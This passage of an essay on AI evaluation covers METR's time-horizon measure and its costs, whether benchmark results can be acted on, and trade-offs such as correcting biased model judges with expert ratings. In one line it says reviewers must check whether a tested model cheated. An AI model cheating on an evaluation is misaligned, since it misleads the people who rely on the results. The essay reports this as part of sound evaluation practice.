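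The unit is easy to grasp, but measuring it requires people to do the tasks. Models' results alone could rank tasks by difficulty but not give their lengths in hours. METR therefore hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. It takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. METR thinks these times are probably too long, since a contractor new to a project works more slowly than someone who knows it.

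Once the human times are available, testing a model takes about 1,000 runs, with six on each task. The runs could in theory finish in a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, tasks need repairs, and reviewers have to check whether the model cheated. METR doesn't get round to testing every model.

The measure also needs tasks that the model fails, because without them the estimate has no upper limit, and METR has been running out of such tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) stressed that its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was imprecise, at 4 hours 49 minutes with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR said that adding or removing a single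 task could move the Opus 4.6 estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

More runs would hardly narrow these intervals. METR needed longer tasks, and timing people on those is expensive. METR pays them at least $50 an hour, so Lee estimates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Having three people attempt each of 20 such tasks would cost $480,000 even if every attempt succeeded, and many of those people would have to leave their jobs to do it. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that the human times for long tasks are already more often guesses.

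ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to include the uncertainty in how long tasks take people, and the intervals around the horizons widened by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any one model's figure. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

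Even accurate measurements of how long tasks take people wouldn't give an even scale of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fitted a flexible curve to results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, the curve was close to the straight line that METR assumes, which is reassuring for recent models.

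### What METR tried in November 2026

METR extended the measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

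METR also tried tasks that no program can mark. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers scored, and to grade philosophical arguments. The researchers considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models graded the arguments less well than people did (Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026)). METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. But such a result takes researchers' time for every model, and "borderline" is much harder to plot than a number of hours. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

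Cheap scoring can also distort results. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that evaluators who need mechanical scoring choose tidy tasks, and that real work is messier. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. The size of the gap is uncertain because the benchmark figures are extrapolated and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. Its direction is more believable because METR had already found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

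### Is infeasibility a fault of the measure?

Bachman and Palmer's ratio for language tests divides available resources by required ones. The evaluator determines what is available, and the measure's design determines most of what is required. The live-conversation test scored 0.4 for a health service with 100 hours of doctors' time to spare, but it would score 2 for a research institute with 500. The test is the same in both cases, so it would be odd to treat the lower score as a defect in it.

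The ratio still allows criticism of a design. If a shorter test would support the same decision, the extra cost is the designer's fault. A measure's requirements can also outgrow any realistic budget. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 40-hour horizon would become about 400 hours within a year, and one person's attempt at a task of that length would cost $20,000 instead of $2,000. The attempt would also take ten working weeks, during which the horizon would grow by more than half. With more money, METR could keep up for longer, but it couldn't time people on ever longer tasks indefinitely. This is a weakness of the measure itself, and METR is responding to it by moving towards estimated times and expert judgement.

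A better design or a bigger budget can't make up for missing access. When a developer withholds its records, the measurement is still feasible for the developer, and a law or a contract could make it feasible for others. Calling the measurement "infeasible" without saying for whom would hide the developer's choice to withhold the records. Makers of a measure should publish what it requires, listing staff hours, fees, calendar time and access separately, so that each evaluator can compare the list with what they have.

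## Usability: whether people can act on a result

A team that can run a test may still not know what to do with the result. *Results-Actionability Gap* (Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), a study of 19 people who build products on language models, reports one such case. At one software company, a researcher asked what would happen if a product scored 0.5 for groundedness, meaning how far its answers are based on the documents customers supply. The developers didn't want to answer. The best plan anyone offered was to "monitor for trends", and nobody would say whether bad scores should lead the company to withdraw the product.

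Usability depends on whether users can interpret the number, whether it suggests an action, and whether they get it in time and in a form their organisation can use.

### Reading the number

Readers need to know which scores count as good. The stereotype benchmark StereoSet produces two scores and defines an ideal model as one that gets 100 on the first and 50 on the second. The 100 means the model always picks an association that makes sense, and the 50 means it picks stereotypes exactly as often as their opposites. Without that explanation, a buyer might assume that a lower stereotype score is always better and prefer a model that scores 35 to one that scores 50.

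A threshold from outside the test can be even more useful. Delobelle and colleagues mention the four-fifths rule, an American guideline on discrimination in hiring, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If software shortlists 30% of men and 21% of women, the rate for women is only 70% of the rate for men. The employer can see that there is a problem and that the rate for women would have to reach 24% to meet the guideline.

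Most AI benchmarks have no such threshold, so users look for a comparison. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in American research, product development and policy. One engineer gave the example of a legal benchmark on which models score between 70% and 80%. Those scores sound too low to rely on, but they are very good if people score 60%. Another engineer compared benchmark scores to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but is a poor guide to which of two people is healthier.

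A single number is easier to explain than several, but it can hide what a user needs to know. One of the data scientists in the study by van der Maden and colleagues, who worked on content moderation, chose the F₁ score because colleagues could follow one number even if they didn't know what F₁ was. It combines precision P, the share of flagged posts that really are abusive, with recall R, the share of abusive posts that the filter flags:

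$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

An abuse filter with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 has an F₁ score of 0.64, and so does one with the two values swapped. The first misses half of all abusive posts, while half of the posts the second flags are not abusive. A manager can compare F₁ scores from month to month, but a developer can't tell from them which fault to fix. For this reason, a research scientist whom Hardy and colleagues interviewed rarely reports a single number, although the developers would like one to optimise.

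### What makers of a measure leave out

Suppose an employer wants to check its hiring software with a measure that meets Delobelle and colleagues' five requirements for actionability. The measure's *motivation* shows whether its makers designed it for a similar problem, and the *construct* shows which harms to which people it covers. The *range and ideal result* show how far the software is from where it should be. The *intended use* states when a result is meaningful. CrowS-Pairs, for example, works only with masked language models, which fill gaps in a text rather than continue it. Evidence of *reliability* lets the employer judge whether a change in the score is due to more than chance.

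To find out how often makers supply this information, the researchers searched a large library of papers on language technology. Out of 1,181 papers, they kept 146 that proposed a new measure of bias.

| Requirement | What the review found |
|---|---|
| Motivation | 20% of papers had no clear one |
| Construct | in 25%, readers could not work out what it was |
| Range and ideal result | 82% gave a range and 77% named an ideal result |
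| Intended use | 47% mentioned none |
| Reliability | 28 papers discussed it according to the text, 59 according to a table |

The two figures for reliability can't both be right. The table is probably the better source, because a percentage elsewhere in the text matches its entries, although the table's rows add up to 143 papers instead of 146. By either figure, most of the papers don't discuss reliability.

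Of the 146 papers, 77% name an ideal result, but only 32% of those discuss it or help readers interpret it, which is about a quarter of the total. A measure can also differ from its stated aim. One paper opens with the danger that software will downgrade women's job applications, then measures stereotypes about groups instead of effects on applicants. Another describes bias as including racism, ageism and sexism, but two of its tests compare flowers with insects and musical instruments with weapons.

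The review covers only what authors wrote, mostly in one research community, so some of these measures may be more useful than their papers suggest. Delobelle and colleagues also accept that a measure could meet all five requirements and still not lead to useful action.

### From a low score to a repair

Amazon's experimental software for ranking job applicants shows how a specific finding can lead to action. Amazon found that the software marked down people who had attended women's colleges or used the word "women's" in their applications. It first edited the software to treat those terms neutrally. Later it stopped using the software to rank people and kept a much weaker version for tasks such as removing duplicate profiles. Delobelle and colleagues don't know exactly how Amazon measured the bias, but the results showed whom the software disadvantaged and which words were involved.

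Chatbot builders can seldom tell from a result what to change. In the study by van der Maden and colleagues, 17 of the 19 practitioners had trouble turning results into improvements. Some results were too vague. A woman who tried out a training chatbot found it patronising, and the team took the complaint seriously but couldn't tell whether to change the tone, the persona, the length of the replies or the order of the conversation. Other results were precise but had too many possible causes. One designer said that a score of 4.6 out of ten doesn't help a team improve a product if nobody knows what caused it. A low score might come from the prompt, the model, its temperature setting or the search system that finds documents for it.

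The study recommends three remedies. Before building each component, a team should write down its most likely failure, how they would detect it and what they could change. They should also keep a log of what they tried and what happened, and change one thing at a time.

If six components have two settings each, trying every combination takes 64 runs, while changing one component at a time takes seven. But one interviewee said that a fault can lie in a combination of components, and single changes may never reveal such a fault. A higher score may also be noise. As the comparison of 80% with 82% showed, a 2-point gain on a 500-question test may be chance, so a team that keeps every change followed by a higher score will keep some that did nothing.

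Twelve of the interviewees began with "vibe checks", in which they tried the system informally to see whether its answers felt right. Van der Maden and colleagues argue that these may be a necessary response to unpredictable systems, rather than a stopgap until better metrics arrive. This is plausible, because a person who reads a bad answer can often see what is wrong with it, which a score doesn't show. But the interviews show only that practitioners value these checks. Nobody compared the products of teams that do and don't rely on them.

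Wanting actionable results can also narrow what people measure. Some of the practitioners interviewed by Harvey and colleagues gave low priority to measuring a harm if they had no plan for reducing it. That makes sense for a developer with limited time. But a customer could respond to the same measurement by not buying the product, so a harm with no known remedy may still be worth measuring.

### How practitioners choose an instrument

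Harvey and colleagues wanted to know why practitioners who evaluate language-model systems so often don't use the instruments that researchers publish for measuring representational harms, such as stereotyping and demeaning language. They recruited participants through professional networks, social media and referrals. They also emailed 73 practitioners they didn't know, which led to one interview. Many people declined because of confidentiality agreements. Twelve practitioners took part in the summer of 2024, including six from large technology companies and three from AI start-ups.

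All 12 first looked at whether an instrument was valid and whether it was specific enough to their system and its setting. Most of those who considered interpretability and actionability did so only after an instrument had met both criteria. They cared about reliability in principle, but none reported rejecting a public instrument because its results were unstable. Harvey and colleagues suggest that instruments usually failed on validity or specificity before anyone checked their reliability.

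This order is sensible, since repeating a test that measures the wrong thing is of little use. But when an instrument does pass the first checks, a practitioner who is used to stopping there may treat one noisy score as exact. The interviews can't show how common any of this is, because people who had struggled with public instruments were probably more willing to talk. The interviewers also asked about each of their seven criteria, which may have kept participants from thinking of others.

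Some instruments went unused for reasons unrelated to their quality:

- *Licences.* One company made its own version of a dataset because it could not use the original.
- *Security.* Another had promised customers not to send their data outside, which made public tools hard to use, especially those without open code.
- *Time.* Practitioners sometimes built a new test because they had no time to look for an existing one.
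- *Fit with existing routines.* One organisation wanted about 30 test cases that must never fail, and it was unclear how to extract those from a large benchmark.
- *Speed.* Some instruments were too slow to check a system's replies while customers were using it.

Makers can remove some of these obstacles by releasing instruments in separate parts that an organisation can run on its own computers with its own data, but they can do little if a company allows no time for evaluation.

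Results can also arrive too late. One data scientist told van der Maden and colleagues that when problems emerge near the end of development, everyone decides to release the product and deal with them afterwards, but nobody does. People may also keep using a result after the system has changed. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems and found none that explicitly stated what would make its findings out of date, such as further training of the model.

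### One score, three users

Suppose a developer's new medical chatbot gives acceptable advice in 91% of test conversations, up from 88% for the previous version. The developer, a regulator and a health service that might buy the chatbot all see the 91% figure, but each has a different decision to make.

| User | Decision | What the user needs besides the 91% |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | whether to keep the new version | the old version's score on the same test, and the replies that got worse |
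| Purchaser | whether to use it with local patients | results on those patients' questions, and a comparison with the present service |
| Regulator | whether to allow it on the market | the rate of serious harm, a threshold, and evidence that others can check |

Suppose the model judge is too lenient and scores both versions 5 points too high, so that the true figures are 83% and 86%. The developer is still right that the new version is 3 points better, because the error cancels out. But a health service that requires 90% would approve the new version based on its measured 91%, even though its true figure falls short. A constant systematic error therefore matters little when someone compares two versions, but it can lead to the wrong decision when that decision depends on the actual level.

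This helps explain what Hardy and colleagues found when they interviewed 19 people working in research, product development and policy. Interviewees in all three groups were comfortable using benchmarks to compare models. Researchers often treated a higher score as success in itself, but people in product development and policy usually wanted further evidence. One policy researcher explained that informing policy requires knowing what a system can do in absolute terms. Only three interviewees worked in policy, so the study provides better evidence about developers.

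The interviewees also gave more weight to bad scores than to good ones. When a score dropped, developers looked for a mistake, and one research engineer said that a very poor result could end a project. A high score was rarely enough to approve a release. This is reasonable if the test is easier than the real work, because a chatbot that fails on tidy exam questions will probably fail with patients too, but one that passes may still fail on harder cases.

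Purchasers often depend on what the seller chooses to tell them. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied a form with 23 open questions that American state and local governments ask AI vendors to complete. They interviewed 19 people on both sides and read 39 completed forms. Governments wanted to use the answers to check products and assess risks, but vendors often treated the form as marketing or as a low-risk obligation. The answers often lacked the detail about evaluation a purchaser would need, partly because vendors worried about legal risk and competitors. The coalition of governments behind the form mainly checks that it is complete, so each agency has to judge the answers itself. The form did help agencies and vendors start a conversation, so a purchaser could use it to decide what to ask next.

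Regulators face a similar problem with less time for each product. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that they increasingly require evaluations without defining benchmarks, metrics or methods. Companies can therefore choose tests that suit their products, but officials must work out how much weight to give each score. Staufer and colleagues interviewed ten experts, two of whom said that policymakers are short of time and technical knowledge and so often read evaluation reports only at a high level. Auditors made more use of the reports. Even a careful reader would struggle with many of them, since only seven of the 20 stated what resources the evaluators had, such as their level of access to the model.

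*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes developers as having user data and internal test results as well as public scores, while regulators work from leaderboards, technical reports and audits. A developer can therefore look up the conversations behind the missing 9%, but a regulator may have only the percentage. The groups do overlap. Three of the 12 people interviewed for *Evaluation Cards* (2026) run evaluations or lead evaluation teams at government agencies, and the researchers counted them as both technical and policy users.

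Users also differ in what they can do. Delobelle and colleagues point out that developers can change a system, companies can delay or withdraw it, and regulators can impose fines or bans. Members of the public can often only refuse to use it. Delobelle and colleagues therefore advise makers of measures to decide whose action a measure should support, and to express its results in terms of actual harm if the audience is not technical. For the chatbot, "one missed emergency in every 400 conversations" would mean more to a patient than a score on a logarithmic scale.

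### Is usability only a part of validity?

Usability might not need its own heading if validity covers how a measurement is used as well as what it means. Consequential validity, the disputed idea that the effects of using a score bear on its validity, already covers decisions that people make because of the score. Hypothesis validity is even closer to usability. Delobelle and colleagues grant that actionability can be seen as a narrower form of it, because an actionable bias score supports a hypothesis that some particular step would reduce the bias. They keep actionability separate to draw attention to such hypotheses, which makers of measures tend to neglect.

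That is a practical reason to separate usability from validity, but the two ideas largely overlap when it comes to the link between a result and an action. Someone who judges validity by purpose can describe the developers' difficulty as a validity problem, because a groundedness score may be valid for tracking a product over time but not for finding the faulty component.

The rest of usability is harder to treat as part of validity. Amazon's findings were good enough for its managers to act on, but applicants and regulators couldn't act on them because the company hadn't published them. Publication would have let applicants withdraw and regulators consider penalties, without changing what the findings meant. Similarly, a licence that rules out commercial use limits who can act on a dataset, and delivering an accurate report a week after the product's release limits what people can do with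 it, but neither changes what the results mean.

A measure can also be easy to act on but invalid. For example, a licensing exam has a clear pass mark, but it isn't a valid test of a medical chatbot. Truong and colleagues conclude that nobody should use an invalid measure, however usable it is.

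## How the four criteria trade off

Evaluators can rarely improve a measure on all four criteria at once. Expert marking makes a test more valid but too expensive for many evaluators. With cheaper marking, they can include more questions on the same budget, but the test may measure the wrong thing. Even validity and reliability, which usually go together, can conflict.

### When a more consistent test is a worse one

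Noise limits how strongly a score can correlate with anything else. Suppose two measures have reliabilities r<sub>xx</sub> and r<sub>yy</sub>, and the qualities behind them correlate at ρ. If their errors are unrelated, researchers can expect to observe a correlation of about

$$r_{xy} = \rho\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}$$

Psychologists call this shrinkage "attenuation". For example, a coding benchmark might have a reliability of 0.5 among leading models, and a survey of how useful programmers find those models might have a reliability of 0.8. Even if coding ability completely determined usefulness, the two sets of scores would correlate at only √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.63. Someone who saw that figure might conclude that the benchmark misses much of what programmers care about, even though noise explains the whole shortfall. If the benchmark's reliability rose to 0.9, the highest possible correlation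 would be about 0.85.

Making a test more reliable usually makes it more valid, but Jane Loevinger showed in 1954 that it can also make it less valid. She called this the attenuation paradox. Suppose a test has 100 questions so alike that a model that can answer one can answer them all. Every model scores 0 or 100 and would get the same score again, so the test is perfectly reliable, but it only sorts models into two groups. If ability follows a bell curve and half the models pass, scores correlate with ability at about 0.80. A test with questions of varied difficulty could have a reliability of only 0.81 and still correlate with ability at √0.81, or 0.90, if its scores rise steadily with ability.

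Test makers run a similar risk when they drop questions that correlate poorly with the rest. Suppose medical competence consists of five equally important skills, which correlate with one another at 0.25. Questions about the same skill correlate at 0.4, and questions about different skills at 0.1. The test has room for 20 questions.

| The 20 questions | Cronbach's alpha | Correlation with overall competence |
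|---|---|---|
| All on one skill | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Four on each skill | 0.78 | 0.92 |

Makers who chose questions by their internal consistency would pick the narrow test, which is a much worse measure of competence.

Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser described the general problem in the 1950s, borrowing the terms bandwidth and fidelity from communications engineering. In a fixed amount of testing time, an examiner can learn a little about many qualities (bandwidth) or a lot about one (fidelity). The right choice depends on the decision. A health service comparing chatbots for general use needs breadth, but if it already suspects that its chatbot misses strokes, it should use all 20 questions on strokes. Truong and colleagues suggest choosing between depth and breadth by considering how common and severe each harm is and who bears it. In their example, developers of a medical system might first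 test thoroughly for biases that could cause misdiagnosis in under-served communities, and leave differences in writing style for later.

### Fifty dollars or five cents

Money creates a conflict between validity and feasibility. Suppose a company wants the average quality of its chatbot's answers on a scale from 0 to 100. Expert ratings cost $50 each and are right on average. A model judge costs 5 cents a rating but scores answers 5 points too high. With either, ratings of individual answers have a standard deviation of 40 points. If b is the bias, s the standard deviation and n the number of ratings, the typical total error is

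$$E = \sqrt{b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}}$$

| Budget | Expert ratings | Error with experts | Judge ratings | Error with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 10 | 12.6 | 10,000 | 5.0 |
| $3,200 | 64 | 5.0 | 64,000 | 5.0 |
| $10,000 | 200 | 2.8 | 200,000 | 5.0 |

With a budget below about $3,200, the company gets a more accurate estimate from the biased judge, because ten experts' ratings vary so much. Above that, it should hire the experts, because collecting more ratings from the judge doesn't reduce its 5-point bias.

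The break-even budget is inversely proportional to the square of the bias. If the judge were off by 2.5 points, experts would do better only once the company's budget exceeded about $12,800. If it were off by 10 points, that threshold would be about $800. But nobody can measure a judge's bias without paying for some expert ratings.

The bias can be far larger than 5 points. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports an experiment in which a judge accepted or rejected the same answers from two question-answering benchmarks while only the mix of accepted and rejected examples in its prompt changed. When most examples were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate differed from human consensus by 29.5 points on one benchmark and 19.5 on the other. An equally large majority of rejections had no such effect. If the company's judge were off by 29.5 points, two expert ratings would be a better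 guide than any number of judge ratings. Balancing the examples removed the inflation, though the judge still made mistakes on individual answers. The experiment covered only one judge and one answering model, so other judges may be more or less sensitive.

### Correcting the judge with a few expert ratings

The company doesn't have to choose between the experts and the judge. It can have the judge rate everything, ask experts to rate a random sample of the same answers, and use the average disagreement to correct the judge's average:

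$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (E_j - J_j)$$

Here J is a judge's rating, E is an expert's, N is the number of answers the judge rated and n is the number the experts rated. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, trace it to older work on missing data; in this case, expert ratings are missing for most answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that for a yes-or-no judge the corrected estimate is right on average, whatever the sample sizes.

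With $3,200, the company could buy 4,000 judge ratings for $200 and 60 expert ratings for $3,000. If the gap between expert and judge has a standard deviation of 20 points from one answer to the next, the error of the corrected average is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{40^2}{4000} + \frac{20^2}{60}} \approx 2.7$$

which is about half of what the same money would achieve with experts or the judge alone. The judge's constant 5-point error drops out completely. What matters is how unpredictably the judge and the experts differ. If that standard deviation were 40 points instead of 20, the error would be 5.2, and the company would do slightly better to spend everything on experts. A refinement called PPI++ reduces the weight of a poor judge.

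Dell and Rambachan give a formula for how many expert ratings such a combination is worth. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the experts', and N includes the answers that the experts rated, the number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nN}{n + (N-n)(1-\rho^2)}$$

In the example ρ is 0.875, so combining the 60 expert ratings with the judge's ratings gives an estimate as precise as about 244 expert ratings would alone. With a ρ² of 0.4 the equivalent would be 99 expert ratings, and with 0.2 only 75. These figures fit the rules of thumb that Arawjo (2026) derived from simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, which are that a judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use below 0.2. Arawjo's software does not report any statistics with fewer than 15 expert ratings. For yes-or-no labels, Dell and Rambachan think a couple of hundred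 expert labels are often enough if the judge is reasonably accurate.

Evaluators have to choose the experts' sample at random or know each answer's chance of selection. If they look for abusive replies by sending experts only those that contain certain words, the ratings can't show how the judge errs on abuse phrased in other words. Evaluators can still send experts more of the difficult answers, as long as they weight the results. An answer that had a one-in-ten chance of selection, for example, counts ten times. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) develops rules for deciding which answers to send for the more expensive expert rating. These rules save more when the judge's errors are concentrated in some kinds of answer than when it is equally unreliable on all of them.

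Many researchers skip the correction because their judge agrees well with people. They report the agreement statistic, then run significance tests on the judge's scores as if people had given them. Arawjo found that for many statistics used with numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A likely reason is that such a judge makes little random error, so even a small bias can produce a significant difference. Suppose a judge agrees very well with human graders but adds 2 points to long essays, and one of two writing tools produces longer essays of equal quality. With 1,000 essays from each tool and a standard deviation of 15 points, the false difference of 2 points is about three standard errors, which most journals would accept as significant.

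A correction can make things worse if evaluators calibrate the judge on one model and apply the result to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines this shortcut, which saves labelling costs. It relies on a different correction that uses two error rates: sensitivity, the share of right answers the judge accepts, and specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects. If the judge accepts a share p of all answers, the corrected accuracy is

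$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{J}, \qquad J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

Suppose model A is right 70% of the time and model B 75%. The judge rejects 60% of wrong answers from either model. It accepts 90% of A's right answers but only 80% of B's, perhaps because B words them unusually. It therefore passes 75% of A's answers and 70% of B's. Correcting both scores with the rates measured on A, where J is 0.5, gives 70% for A and 60% for B. B is really 5 points ahead, but the uncorrected scores put it 5 points behind and the corrected scores put it 10 points behind. A smaller J would magnify the error more, because the correction divides by J.

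Fiedler found a real reversal of this kind when comparing two small open models on biology questions. With the shared correction, the wrong model came out ahead with high confidence. One judge had a J of only 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Corrections calibrated separately for each model performed better in Fiedler's simulations, but they need expert ratings for every model, which removes much of the saving.

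Every correction also takes the experts' judgments as the standard. If their rubric leaves out what matters to patients, the corrected score will be a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Dell and Rambachan therefore recommend that researchers closely supervise a modest sample rather than use a large one full of mistakes.

### Cheap substitutes for people

Benchmarks that use a language model in place of a human customer save a great deal of time and money. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested one agent on τ-bench with different models as the customer, and found gaps of up to 9 points in the agent's success rate. The agent succeeded on 67.0% of the retail tasks with Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and on 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5, a difference that would look like real progress if it separated two agents.

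The researchers compared simulated runs with real people on 18 of the tasks. On tasks where the agent had succeeded in three out of five simulated runs, it succeeded with American participants only 39.0% of the time, and on tasks where it had failed all five, it succeeded 30.8% of the time. The 30.8% partly reflects how they picked the tasks, because an agent that happens to fail a task five times in a row will tend to do better when it tries again. This effect can't easily explain the drop from 60% to 39.0%, because 39.0% is further from the simulated average than 60% is.

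Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran all 165 τ-bench tasks with 451 people and compared these people with 31 simulated customers. The simulated customers were too cooperative, giving all their details at once and seldom objecting when the agent made a mistake, which made the tasks easier than with people. More capable models did not reliably make more realistic customers.

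How much this matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. When GPT-4o played the customer, the agent's success rates differed from those with people by an average of 9.6 points across difficulty levels, not much more than the 8.1 points by which separate groups of people differed from one another. But GPT-4o scored only 31.5 out of 100 for how closely its communication style matched people's, while people scored 87.4 when compared with one another. A company might accept this simulation for a rough success rate, but it shouldn't use it to find out what frustrates customers. Running a random sample of the tasks with real people would allow the same kind of correction as for a model judge, provided the sample includes the groups the simulation represents worst.

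Blocklists, which flag any text containing a forbidden word, are even cheaper. Harvey and colleagues use them as an analogy for instruments designed mainly to handle large volumes. A blocklist flags every use of a slur, though members of the group it targets sometimes reclaim the word and use it among themselves without hostility. Suppose one online forum contains 20 hostile uses of a slur, and a forum run by the targeted group contains 5 hostile uses and 60 friendly ones. A blocklist counts 20 in the first forum and 65 in the second, which makes the targeted group's forum look more than three times as abusive. Reliability tests would not reveal this error, because the blocklist gives the same counts every time it runs on the same text.

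Caban gives a similar example from automatic marking. A program that looks for the word "Paris" in answers about the capital of France will always accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is".

Somewhat more expensive methods can still agree only weakly with human judgement. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) built metrics automatically from fewer than 100 pieces of human feedback per task. With the better of two judge models, these metrics matched human ratings more closely than the alternatives did on all five tasks. But the rank correlations ranged only from 0.15, for predicting which code suggestions programmers accept, to 0.38, for product descriptions. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.38 means the metric and the human raters order 69% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. Noise in the human ratings also lowers these correlations, so the metrics may be better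 than they look. A developer could use them to sort through early prototypes, but they are weak evidence for choosing between two finished products.

### One setting or many

A test designed for one hospital's patients will usually fit those patients better than a general medical benchmark, but other hospitals can't easily use it or compare their results with it. Harvey and colleagues regard this conflict as unavoidable because instruments that are more specific to one context tend to be harder to adapt to others.

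Much of the conflict is about cost. Suppose a good test costs $100,000 to build. If 50 health services share one, each pays $2,000, but if each builds its own, each pays $100,000. They could also share one set of questions and each add a local part for, say, $10,000, bringing the total to $12,000 per service. They could then compare chatbots on the shared questions and still find out how well each chatbot handles local patients' language and local emergency services. Harvey and colleagues recommend something close to this: open instruments made of separate parts that users can change. Each service would still have to check the validity of its adapted version.

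Small groups of users are the worst served when expected reuse determines which instruments get built. One practitioner whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed speaks a European language with few digital resources and considered developing an instrument in it, but gave up the idea because few people would probably adopt it. That decision was reasonable if the number of users has to justify the effort of development, but it left speakers of the language with tests designed for other people.

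### Rules for combining the criteria

Truong and colleagues' rule against using invalid measures makes validity a precondition, much like the National Quality Forum's must-pass criteria. Van der Vleuten's 1996 formula for medical exams instead multiplies five qualities:

$$U = R \times V \times E \times A \times C$$

U is the exam's overall usefulness, R its reliability and V its validity. E is its educational impact, meaning its effect on how students learn, and A is how acceptable it is to the people involved. C is cost, which must be scored so that a cheaper exam gets a higher value. Van der Vleuten meant the formula as an aid to thinking about compromises, and weights can make one quality count for more than another. Even without exact numbers, the formula implies that an exam is useless if any quality is zero.

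The rules give different results for two measures from the medical example. One is the test with live conversations and doctors' reviews, which is valid but too expensive for the health service. The other is a cheap model judge that scores answers 5 points too high.

If validity is a precondition, the live test passes. That is the right judgement of the test, but the health service still has nothing it can use. Multiplying the scores for the four criteria gives the live test zero, but only for evaluators who can't pay for it.

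The precondition is harder to apply to the biased judge. If "valid" means free of systematic error, the judge fails, even though its total error in the budget example can be smaller than that of the experts a small budget would pay for. Truong and colleagues are writing about measures that don't capture the intended concept, so they need not reject a judge with a small, known error. But whoever applies their rule has to decide how much error is too much, which depends on how close the score is to the decision threshold.

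The product works well for a slightly biased measure, because the bias lowers V only a little, but it works poorly for a cheap measure that is badly invalid, such as a licensing exam used to judge how a chatbot deals with real patients. The values below are invented.

| Measure | R | V | E | A | C | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly biased judge | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.58 |
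| Licensing exam | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| Live conversations, barely affordable | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.13 |

The exam ranks above the live conversations even though it is a poor measure of safety with patients. Its low price makes up for its lack of validity, which the precondition would prevent.

The better rule is to set a minimum level of validity based on the decision, treat the budget as a limit rather than a quality to score, and then choose the option, or combination of options, with the smallest total error. If the health service scored each measure separately, it could reject the live test as too expensive and the judge as too biased, even though 60 expert reviews and 4,000 judge ratings would together do better than either. If it can't afford any option that reaches the minimum, it can make a narrower claim, look for partners to share the cost, or decide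 without a score and say so.

### Do losses of validity multiply?

Caban also multiplies, but across the stages of a single test instead of across criteria. In an agent benchmark, someone writes the tasks, a simulated user or environment responds to the agent, and a scorer judges the result. Caban gives each stage a validity between 0 and 1 and proposes that

$$V_{\text{total}} \le V_1 \times V_2 \times V_3$$

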